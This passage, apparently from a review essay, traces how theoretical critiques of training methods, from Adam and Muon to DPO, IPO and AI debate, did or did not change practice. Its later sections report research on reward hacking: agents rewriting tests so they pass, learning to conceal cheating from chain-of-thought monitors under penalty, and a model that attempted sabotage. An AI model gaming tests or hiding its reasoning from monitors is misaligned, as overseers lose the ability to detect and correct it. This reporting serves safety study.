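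Wen and colleagues briefly mention repairs for Adam's convergence in their review of earlier research, but none of the ten rivals is such a repair. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) does include one, ADOPT. It reorders Adam's operations so that the optimizer provably converges on smooth non-convex problems, a class of problems that AMSGrad's proof doesn't cover. On models with 124 million parameters, ADOPT beat AdamW in short runs, and with larger batches it was also among the best optimizers in longer runs. At 720 million parameters, two other optimizers, AdEMAMix and MARS, performed best.

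Semenov and colleagues trained about 2,900 models, yet their ranking of optimizers differs from that of Wen and colleagues, who put Muon and its relatives ahead of MARS. Wen and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from batch size and learning-rate tuning. A practitioner who reads both papers has good reason to stay with AdamW until another optimizer does better in a test on their own model.

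Results from AlgoPerf, a timed competition, are similar. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes the first round, in which ten teams entered 18 algorithms that all ran on the same hardware. Distributed Shampoo won among algorithms with tunable settings, and Schedule-Free AdamW won among those without. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports new results on a version of the benchmark that adds a language model. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, and the runner-up, with the settings it used, was effectively equivalent to AdamW.

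### How Muon displaced AdamW in some large models

Muon is the clearest recent case of a new optimizer getting past this resistance. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for the weight matrices inside a network. Like Adam, it keeps a running average $M$ of past gradients. Any matrix can be written as

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ describe directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ says how strongly $M$ acts along each of them. Muon drops $\Sigma$ and updates the weights with $UV^\top$. If $M$ is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, a plain gradient step moves the weights a hundred times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon moves them equally far in both. In practice it computes $UV^\top$ only approximately, with a few matrix multiplications.

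Several developers of large open-weight models have used it.

| Model | Parameters | Use of Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | A variant called MuonClip |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | Muon |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | Muon |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in a lookup memory | Muon for most weight matrices, with some split into smaller parts first |

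The list can't show how common Muon is among the leading closed models, because their makers rarely disclose which optimizers they use. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (July 2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues still called Adam-style optimizers the most common choice for training language models. Developers who train with Muon also still use AdamW for some parameters, such as the normalization weights and biases in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

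Theory helped people invent Muon. An older optimizer, Shampoo, multiplies the gradient $G$ on both sides by matrices built from averages of past gradients, and its inventors had proved that it converges on convex problems. Khona and colleagues show what happens if one turns the averaging off:

$$(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\,G\,(G^\top G)^{-1/4} = U\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top = UV^\top .$$

Shampoo and Muon make the same update when both are run without averaging. This kind of analysis suggested the update but didn't prove that it would train a language model faster.

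Speed tests persuaded people to use Muon. It first attracted attention in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where it raised the record speed by 35%. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that in later tests at billion-parameter scale, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same loss. That is a far larger advantage than the 10% Wen and colleagues measured against a better-tuned AdamW. Khona and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that, with batches of up to 100 million tokens, training got worse with AdamW but remained stable with Muon.

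The developers' stated reasons fit this account. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites faster convergence and greater stability as reasons for using Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses theoretical work on how much attention heads differ to explain a refinement that treats each head's weights separately. It also reports that the refinement outperformed ordinary Muon, and that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 had found the same. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a much smaller project for Portuguese, ran its own pilot on 25 billion tokens before switching. Gradients fluctuated less with Muon and AdamW together (0.077 on the project's measure of volatility) than with AdamW alone (0.191).

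Muon also uses less memory than Adam, because it stores one running average instead of two. PyTorch reports a 9% reduction per processor in one test and calls Muon a serious contender to replace Adam as the default. NVIDIA, whose chips most of these companies use, has added Muon support to its training software. The evidence for later stages of training is weaker. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* cites one report of minor gains and others of harm or instability.

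The switch from Adam to Muon would rate level 3 for large open-weight models, but it doesn't belong in the table of critiques because neither DeepSeek report cites Adam's failure to converge as a reason for switching. That would have been a bad reason, since Muon also fails to converge on Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample.

### Five features tested one at a time

Several features might explain why some critiques changed a default, and the table compares critiques with and without each one. The last two columns count only the four changes with at least fairly strong attribution: the corrections to Q-learning's overestimation, weight decay, GAN training and GRPO's length bias.

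| Feature | Level 3 or above, with it | Without it | Well-attributed changes, with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users had already seen the failure | 4 of 7 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| The repair was cheap | 5 of 11 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 6 |
| The repair improved a measured result | 5 of 6 | 1 of 11 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 11 |
| The assumptions matched real use | 3 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 9 | 1 of 8 |
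| A library or large laboratory carried it | 5 of 10 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 7 |

Users had already seen the failure in seven cases: perceptrons, boosting on noisy labels, divergence, overestimation, GANs, GRPO's growing answers (which many people took for a good sign) and the unstable KL penalty. A visible failure gives people a reason to read the critique, but also a reason to find their own solution first, as happened with divergence. Divergence fits this pattern worst, because many researchers had seen value learning fail before Baird's proof and practitioners still ignored the repairs that theorists offered.

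Weight decay could arguably move into this group, because researchers were already debating in 2017 whether models trained with Adam do worse on new data than models trained with plain gradient descent. That complaint is vaguer than the one about uneven decay, however. Moving weight decay would sharpen the contrast to 5 of 8 against 1 of 9.

An easy fix seems nearly necessary for a critique to change practice. The critiques of perceptrons, AdaBoost's margins, convex losses, divergence, the Wasserstein GAN and batch normalization are the six without one, and none led to a change that can clearly be attributed to it. But an easy fix is clearly not enough. Restoring the missing discount factor takes one multiplication per step, and hardly anyone does it. A fix can also become easier over time. The 1993 remedies for overestimation were awkward, and people adopted the correction only after Double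 DQN made it almost effortless.

The third feature separates the cases best. Six repairs improved something people measure: support vector machines (on some problems), Double DQN, the GAN penalty, AdamW, GRPO's length correction and random search. The length correction shortened wrong answers without raising or lowering accuracy. Of the six, only random search didn't change a default, although it found good settings in fewer trials than grid search. One reason may be that people who tune by hand or by grid never see what random search would have found. Random search did convince some users, including Schmidt and colleagues, who chose it for their benchmark, citing its efficiency over grid search and Bergstra and Bengio's paper.

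Whether a critique changed practice depended less on how well its assumptions matched real use than on whether it offered a repair that someone had tried on realistic problems. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, uses the term "transfer gap" to describe how theorems about idealized cases rarely predict anything one can observe in a real model. Many of the critiques that practitioners ignored have this gap, including Long and Servedio's. The GAN example is just as idealized, but people used its penalty because it also worked on ImageNet. The experiments on batch normalization, by contrast, used ordinary image classifiers but gave practitioners nothing to change.

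The last feature is partly circular, since the uptake scale counts library settings. AMSGrad fits the pattern worst, because PyTorch and Keras both offer it but few people turn it on. A prominent model that uses a repair probably increases uptake more than a library setting does, as BERT did for separate weight decay and StyleGAN did for the GAN penalty. But large laboratories choose repairs that work in their own tests, so their use of a repair may result from the third feature rather than being a separate cause.

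### Three matched pairs

Comparing two similar critiques removes some of the differences that confuse the counts.

AMSGrad and AdamW are small changes to Adam, proposed within about a year of each other. AMSGrad came with a striking proof and a guarantee for convex problems. AdamW had no comparable theorem, and it gave up the fixed objective that Adam with a penalty had. However, AdamW lowered test error and made tuning easier without using more memory. AMSGrad was about as accurate as Adam, and Schmidt and colleagues found that its default settings did badly compared with well-tuned rivals. Practitioners chose AdamW for its better results, despite its weaker theory. The comparison is imperfect because Google's use of AdamW to train BERT gave it publicity that AMSGrad never had.

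Baird's example and the GAN with one parameter per network are both tiny systems that reproduce a failure users already knew. Mescheder and colleagues offered a penalty that people could add to an existing loss, and images showing that it helped. The repairs for Baird's example had few good results on deep networks. This difference suggests that the quality of the repair mattered, but the two papers appeared 23 years apart, and in 1995 there were no shared deep learning libraries through which a better repair could have spread.

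The two halves of the GRPO critique are the best-matched pair. Both come from the same paper, and each would remove one division. TRL's maintainers stopped dividing by each answer's length but kept dividing by the standard deviation. The main difference is that dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates at a reasonable size when users write reward functions on different scales. Removing that step also brought no clear gain in accuracy.

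This suggests that a sixth feature is whether the supposed flaw has a benefit the critique omits. Omitting the discount factor lets agents learn from the later part of a long game. Clipping gradients discards the rare large gradients that matter in Adam's counterexample, but it prevents crashes. Nobody seems to have had a comparable reason to keep the uneven weight decay. Critics can probably predict the response better by asking what users would lose if the flaw were removed than by asking only whether the proof is correct.

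### The risk of hindsight

Anyone who sorts these cases already knows how they turned out, and may call a repair easy or a result improved because people adopted it. In the strongest pattern, 5 of the 6 critiques that improved a measured result changed practice, compared with 1 of the other 11. If improving a result had nothing to do with uptake, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 185 times. But two of the six improvements are debatable. Support vector machines made more errors on digits than the best networks, and the length correction did not change accuracy. If neither counts as a clear improvement, the split becomes 3 of 4 against 3 of 13, which would occur by chance about once in ten times. Because we had five features to choose from, finding one split like that is unremarkable.

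The cases also aren't independent. Five of them concern Adam's or GRPO's formulas in the same few libraries, three concern AdaBoost, and two of the GRPO rows come from one article. The pairs reduce this problem somewhat, but we also knew the outcomes when we chose the pairs.

ADOPT is a useful test of the pattern because it was not one of the cases used to find it. It is an easy fix for a proven failure, and Semenov and colleagues found that it beat AdamW in several settings. Based on the third feature, one would expect developers to adopt it, but the developers of the large models listed above chose Muon instead. Muon may have appeared to improve results more, or tests of ADOPT on small models may not have convinced them.

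### General views of what theory is for

Leo Breiman, who later tested the margin explanation with arc-gv, wrote in 1995 that mathematical theory is not critical to the development of machine learning. He had noticed the growing emphasis on theory while refereeing papers for the NIPS conference. As an example from statistics, he said that theoretical work by Norbert Wiener and others on the spectra of time series reached practicing statisticians only after John Tukey had developed a heuristic method for estimating a spectrum from data. LeCun similarly said in the alchemy dispute that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them.

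The record supports Breiman on convergence and consistency theorems, which rarely changed a default. If he meant all mathematical arguments, he underrated theory. Support vector machines were about to spread when he wrote, and their wide margin came from Vapnik's theory. Thrun and Schwartz had already calculated the bias that Double DQN later corrected. In both cases, as with Tukey, people started using the idea once someone had turned it into a procedure that worked on data.

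In his blog post *Use of Learning Theory*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford partly disagrees with people who told him that theory is useful only for getting papers published. He accepts that the most direct applications can fail, because worst-case bounds tend to be loose. In his experience, theory is most useful in its crudest forms, such as working out whether a task is a learning problem, what type it is, and whether there are too few examples for a flexible model. It can also get an algorithm's behavior roughly right and leave the details to tuning. In *Precision is not accuracy*, he adds that two groups doubt the mathematics in typical conference papers: applied people who have given up on it, and experienced theorists who know its limits.

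This view fits the table best. All four well-attributed changes rest on short calculations, such as the average of the larger of two noisy numbers, or what happens to a penalty after Adam divides it by $\sqrt{v}$. The most elaborate results, such as Bartlett and Traskin's stopping rule and the later guarantee for Adam, gave users no setting they could adopt. However, the table can't test Langford's main examples, because using theory to decide that a problem needs no machine learning doesn't change a library's defaults.

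Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take the most hopeful view in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They concede that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. But they think a different kind of theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. Instead of proving worst-case limits, researchers would use it to predict the average behavior of large networks and test those predictions by experiment, much as physicists do. They want it to reduce the need for tuning and to help people design data sets.

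Simon and colleagues point to some results that are already practical. Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data, which helps developers divide a computing budget between size and data. Rules for hyperparameter transfer let developers tune a small model and calculate settings for a large one. Wen and colleagues independently describe similar extrapolation as common practice for large models, though developers often fit the curves to measurements instead of deriving them from theory. Simon and colleagues also list optimizers motivated by theory, and Muon's history is consistent with that.

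The table is weak evidence against their forecast, because nearly all its entries are critiques, and most of the theorems behind them concern worst cases or single constructed examples. Their successes so far have helped developers choose settings rather than identify which methods are wrong. They also expect their theory to break down for many small, handcrafted systems, so it would probably explain little about a problem like Baird's six states or Adam's three-step cycle.

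## What the record suggests for research on alignment methods

Alignment methods are training methods meant to make a model act as its developers or users intend. In the cases so far, a critique was most likely to change default practice when it came with an easy fix that improved a measured result. Critiques of alignment methods may fare differently, because a model can misbehave without its scores getting worse.

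### Training from human preferences

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to predict those choices. Finally they train the language model with reinforcement learning to write answers that score well.

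As in the original GRPO objective, developers usually add a KL penalty that keeps the model $\pi$ close to the reference model $\rho$ it started from. With reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best possible model for the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

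$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x .$$

DPO also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The term that depends only on $x$ cancels in the subtraction. The loss for one comparison is therefore

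$$-\ln\sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\rho(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\rho(y^- \mid x)} .$$

The gap $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

### When preferences look certain

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2023 that DPO can overfit when preferences are nearly unanimous. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y^+$, the DPO loss is lowest at $h = \frac1\beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $h$ is the log of the factor by which training raises the odds of $y^+$ over the rejected answer. This value grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. At $p = 1$ the optimal model never writes the rejected answer, however heavily the developers weight the KL penalty.

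This matters even if people disagree. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains, a data set commonly records only one comparison for each pair of answers, so every preference in it looks unanimous.

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the loss with

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

This has its minimum at a finite gap. If people disagree, the best gap is $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$. The table compares the two methods at $\beta = 0.1$.

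| Share of people who prefer the answer | Best gap $h$ under DPO | Best gap $h$ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

A gap of 5 means that training made the preferred answer 148 times as likely relative to the rejected one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues also compared DPO and IPO on an artificial problem with a few fixed choices, where only DPO overfitted.

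The failure occurs when training continues indefinitely, as does AdaBoost's inconsistency, but practitioners typically stop after a few passes through the data, long before any gap becomes infinite.

IPO also has gaps. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that it controls only the ratio between the two compared answers' probabilities, not either probability itself. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 49.5% each and a third answer, C, 1%. People always prefer A to B, and nobody has compared either with C. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that writes A 98% of the time can have zero IPO loss, but so can a model that writes A 1.48% of the time, B 0.01% and C 98.5%. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves more generally that a model that minimizes the IPO loss can drift from the reference model without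 limit if the data cover only some of the possible answers.

The finite target also has a drawback. If the reference model assigns the rejected answer more than 148 times the probability of the preferred one, a gap of 5 isn't enough to reverse the order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the model can then reach zero IPO loss and still rank the two answers wrongly.

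### Preferred answers that become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both probabilities fall. Several groups have observed this in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement and explains where the lost probability goes.

A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, $v$, and each token $z$ in its vocabulary as another list, $W_z$. A token's score is the dot product $W_z \cdot v$, and tokens with higher scores are more likely. When answers are one token long, DPO moves $v$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the two answers have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels most of what their lists share, and the remaining direction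 may raise the score of an unrelated token.

Suppose we train a model to prefer "No" to "Never", with the token vectors

$$W_{\text{No}} = (1,0), \qquad W_{\text{Never}} = (1,1), \qquad W_{\text{Yes}} = (-1,-1).$$

The first number distinguishes negative from positive answers. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(0,-1)$, so training lowers the second number in $v$ and leaves the first unchanged. This raises the score of "Yes" but doesn't change the score of "No".

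| $v$ | Probability of "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| (2, −4) | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| (2, −6) | 12% | 0.03% | 88% |

The loss improves at every step, because "No" gains on "Never". (Real training also changes the token vectors, which this example holds fixed.)

Razin and colleagues saw the same thing in real models. When they trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single question, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose. In a more worrying experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers in which both were often refusals. The share of unsafe requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

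IPO, Azar and colleagues' repair, doesn't solve this problem. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers a wide class of losses that includes IPO, and the one-token experiments gave similar results with it. They instead derived a similarity score for pairs of answers and removed the most similar pairs from the training data. Removing them prevented the loss of refusals and worked better than adding a term that rewards the model for the preferred answer.

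### What open recipes use

TRL offers IPO's loss as an alternative to DPO's, which remains the default. Researchers also use IPO. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes an IPO version of its safety training, partly because IPO limits over-optimization. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) builds its theory on IPO because the best model under IPO's objective has an explicit formula.

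The developers of well-known open models mostly stayed with DPO or other variants of it. The Allen Institute for AI used DPO for OLMo 3 in 2025, between instruction training and reinforcement learning. Meta used it in a late stage of training Llama 4 the same year. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with anchored preference optimization, a variant that also controls how each answer's own probability changes. Azar and colleagues' critique therefore rates level 2 (an optional setting) on the uptake scale, with strong attribution.

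The theory of likelihood displacement rates level 1 because the safeguards in training recipes either predate it or came from other research. Meta's Llama 3 recipe added a term that keeps preferred answers likely in July 2024, three months before Razin and colleagues' paper, and the inventors of SmolLM3's variant had also published by then. OLMo 3 pairs answers from a large model with answers from a very small one, which probably makes the pairs more distinct, as Razin and colleagues recommend. But its developers took this method from separate research on learning from the difference between a strong and a weak model.

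Meanwhile, preference training has become a smaller part of training. Lambert describes it as one of three kinds of training after pretraining, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The newest recipes in the September 2026 edition of his book center on agents and on distillation, in which a model learns from other models' judgments of its own answers. If DPO disappears from large projects, this shift will probably explain it better than either critique, much as the compute it required explains the move away from grid search.

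### Debate between AI systems

RLHF needs people who can tell which answer is better. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, breaking the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until a person can check one of them. If an AI has written a large change to a program, for instance, its opponent might challenge one function, then one line, and finally the version number of a library, which a person can look up. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle far harder questions this way than by working alone.

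The original proof for debate as a training method assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise without that assumption. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of which is false, without either side knowing which. If one claim in 100 is false and the honest debater can challenge only one, a random challenge exposes the flaw 1% of the time. People had already made arguments of this kind in experiments with human debaters.

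*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability is too high or too low and say which, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it cannot identify a bad estimate, so the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

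However, the rules reject some correct arguments. Suppose 100 claims are all true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest estimator can give each claim a probability of 99%, which is off by only one point. If the errors were independent, the conclusion would then have a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. To guarantee that an honest prover wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A program that passes many overlapping tests might qualify, but a long proof in which every step is essential might not. They consider the condition reasonable for human judgments, which are imprecise. The condition limits which true answers a debate can establish, but an honest estimator can defeat false answers without it.

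As with Adam, the proof for the fix contained an error. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities, and three of the authors corrected it. Even the corrected guarantee concerns the best strategies in a game, which real training may not find.

Theory changed research on debate but not deployed training. The 2020 problem led to a 2024 protocol that avoids breaking questions down but requires the debater to write out the whole argument. The same problem later led to the prover-estimator protocol. Experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judge, with some encouraging results. None of the recipes above uses debate, and Anthropic says that research on overseeing models smarter than people has so far been largely theoretical. The critique rates level 1, although the scale fits poorly when there is no existing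 practice to change.

### Penalizing written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer or act, and developers can read these thoughts to look for misconduct. A common form is reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a programming agent might rewrite a test so that it always passes.

It is tempting to penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions such a plan. The argument against this is short. Let $c$ be the chance that the model cheats, $m$ the chance that its reasoning reveals the cheating when it does, $b$ the extra reward from cheating and $\lambda$ the penalty. Cheating then adds

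$$c\,(b - \lambda m)$$

to the expected reward. While $m$ is above $b/\lambda$, the model can gain by cheating less. But it can also gain by revealing less, and once $m$ falls below $b/\lambda$, cheating pays again. If the penalty is twice the extra reward, that happens when the reasoning reveals fewer than half of the cheats. thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a blog post, turns this into a general rule: never train on the signal you use to detect misbehavior.

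The algebra doesn't determine how easily a model can cheat without writing about it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first measured how much a monitor would lose without access to a model's reasoning. During the training of an advanced model, GPT-4o caught 95% of the instances of two widespread hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions.

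They then trained a weaker agent on programming tasks, instructing it not to edit the tests but leaving it able to. To detect cheating, they undid its changes to the tests and checked whether the program still passed. Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more, and it described the cheating so openly in its reasoning that the monitor caught nearly every case. When the reward also required that the monitor not flag its reasoning, the agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. But it still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

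The penalized agent did better on the usual measures, and someone without the special check for cheating would have seen more passed tests and no warnings. Concealment was easy in this case because the hacks were simple and the monitor was given only the agent's reasoning, not its edits. Baker and colleagues think that a model may need to reason openly to carry out more complex hacks, but they expect that need to shrink as models improve.

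Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds evidence from a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

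### A rule and its breaches

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes a company policy against directly grading a model's chain of thought (CoT) and cites the company's earlier experiments as the reason. OpenAI made much the same argument in September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accidental run to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. For these companies the critique rates level 3, with fairly strong attribution. The critique is now partly empirical, but the argument came before the experiments and would still follow without them.

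Following the rule has proved harder than adopting it. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, a technical error let the reward depend on the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic had already reported a separate error. Redwood praised OpenAI in the article for apparently avoiding the mistake, but OpenAI then built an automated check and found that it had graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

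OpenAI found no clear drop in how well monitors could read the affected models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but points out that an average score could miss a rare problem. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the graded episodes, and the grader penalized it only in those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood considers this unlikely.

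### From past critiques to alignment

Someone might use the historical record to predict how developers will respond to critiques of alignment methods. The argument needs three premises:

1. Past critiques changed a default mostly when an easy repair improved a measured result.
2. Developers choose alignment methods the way practitioners choose other training methods.
3. When an alignment method fails, the failure lowers a result that developers measure.

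If the record is a guide, the same kind of critique will succeed again, and theorists who want to influence alignment should look for easy fixes that raise scores.

The preference-training critiques are consistent with the first premise, whose evidence and weaknesses are covered in the previous section. IPO was easy to adopt but had no clear advantage on the benchmarks developers care about, and it stayed an option.

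The rule on written reasoning counts against the second premise. Baker and colleagues' penalized agent solved more tasks, so a developer who followed the scores would have kept the penalty. OpenAI and Google gave up that gain to keep a way of detecting misconduct. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a critic can change practice by persuading a handful of people there, without winning over thousands of library users. But leaving the reasoning alone also saves developers the work of building a grader. We don't know whether the same companies would accept a large loss of capability because of an argument.

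The third premise is the weakest. Alignment failures sometimes show up in a simple score, as one did in the refusal rate that Razin and colleagues measured. But Baker and colleagues' agent improved on the obvious measures while it learned to hide. Hubinger and colleagues (2025) let a model learn reward hacking in Anthropic's real programming environments, and it went on to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have thought the problem solved, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

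The main objection to applying this pattern to alignment is that fixing Adam's weight decay or Q-learning's overestimates improved scores, while fixing an alignment failure may not. If a failure leaves scores unchanged or raises them, developers who follow scores will ignore the critique or even prefer the faulty method. On this reading, the critiques that matter most would have trouble changing practice.

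### Making hidden failures count

One response is to build a test that exposes the failure, so that fixing it improves a score. Baker and colleagues' editable tests did this for cheating. Models can also give the right output for the wrong reason. For example, a game-playing agent that always found a coin at the right end of the level learned to run right, not to seek the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) address this problem by training contrasting beliefs into a model to measure how far it seeks reward.

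OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports on a related property, whether a model can control what its reasoning shows. The result is reassuring, but Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at this, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

Tests of this kind would probably change practice more than stronger proofs would, since practitioners already respond to benchmarks. But once developers train on such a test or use it to choose between models, they reward passing it, and a model may pass more easily by hiding the failure than by avoiding it. Tests of accuracy mostly lack this problem.

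Critics can also publish a fix along with the proof, as the people behind AdamW and the GRPO length correction did. Razin and colleagues came close, because developers can use their similarity score to decide which pairs to remove. The prover-estimator protocol is further from practical use. Its guarantee answers a ten-line objection, but it relies on a game that no published training recipe uses, so a developer persuaded by the proof still has nothing ready to use.

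Rules and commitments don't depend on scores, so they are the natural choice when a failure can't be measured, but the breaches show that they need checks. For written reasoning, Redwood Research suggests a simple check, which is to change only the reasoning in a sample of training episodes and see whether the reward changes. It guesses that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Without such a process, Anthropic's error reached three models. OpenAI discovered its breaches only after it automated the search, so a rule with an automatic check looks much more dependable than a rule alone.

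### When theory pointed the wrong way

Theorists can also err by treating the lack of a guarantee as evidence that a method will fail. Some readers of *Perceptrons*, and later many reinforcement-learning researchers who knew the divergence results, made this mistake and turned away from methods that eventually worked.

Alignment research could repeat this mistake. Nobody has proved that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions, and Baker and colleagues doubt that it ever could completely. If developers had insisted on such a proof, they would have rejected a monitor that caught 95% of the instances of two common hacks. Similarly, the obfuscated arguments problem shows that one form of debate can fail against a clever opponent, but not how often trained models would argue that way or whether a flawed debate is still better than none.

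Theoretical arguments can also lead researchers to the wrong method. Before these experiments, many researchers favored supervising a model's reasoning step by step over rewarding only its final answers. Ought, a research organization, described this as "safety by construction", because a model would be rewarded only for reasoning that people approve of. Baker and colleagues tested a form of step-by-step supervision, and it made the model's reasoning less informative. They now recommend keeping some training that rewards only outcomes, so that training gives models less incentive to disguise their reasoning.

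Wrongly trusting an alignment method can do more harm than wrongly abandoning a good training method. Researchers who wrongly gave up neural networks lost years, but others could return to the method later. A developer who wrongly trusts an alignment method may not find out from any test, and could give the model a great deal of access before discovering the mistake. Developers therefore have a reason to take a critique seriously before the failure appears, but this doesn't make an untested alternative any safer.

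### How well people and models judge safety research

If scores can't determine which critiques deserve attention, someone has to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how consistently experienced AI safety researchers judge proposed experiments. A language model wrote the proposals, and four researchers rated each group. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their ratings.

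| Which preferences count | Estimated agreement between researchers |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, only where researchers felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The same, only where scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5 | 77% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the first impressions of experienced researchers barely agreed. The last row describes the final benchmark of 92 pairs, which contains only the clearest cases. A stricter estimate, from the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, is 83%.

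AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of models means little.

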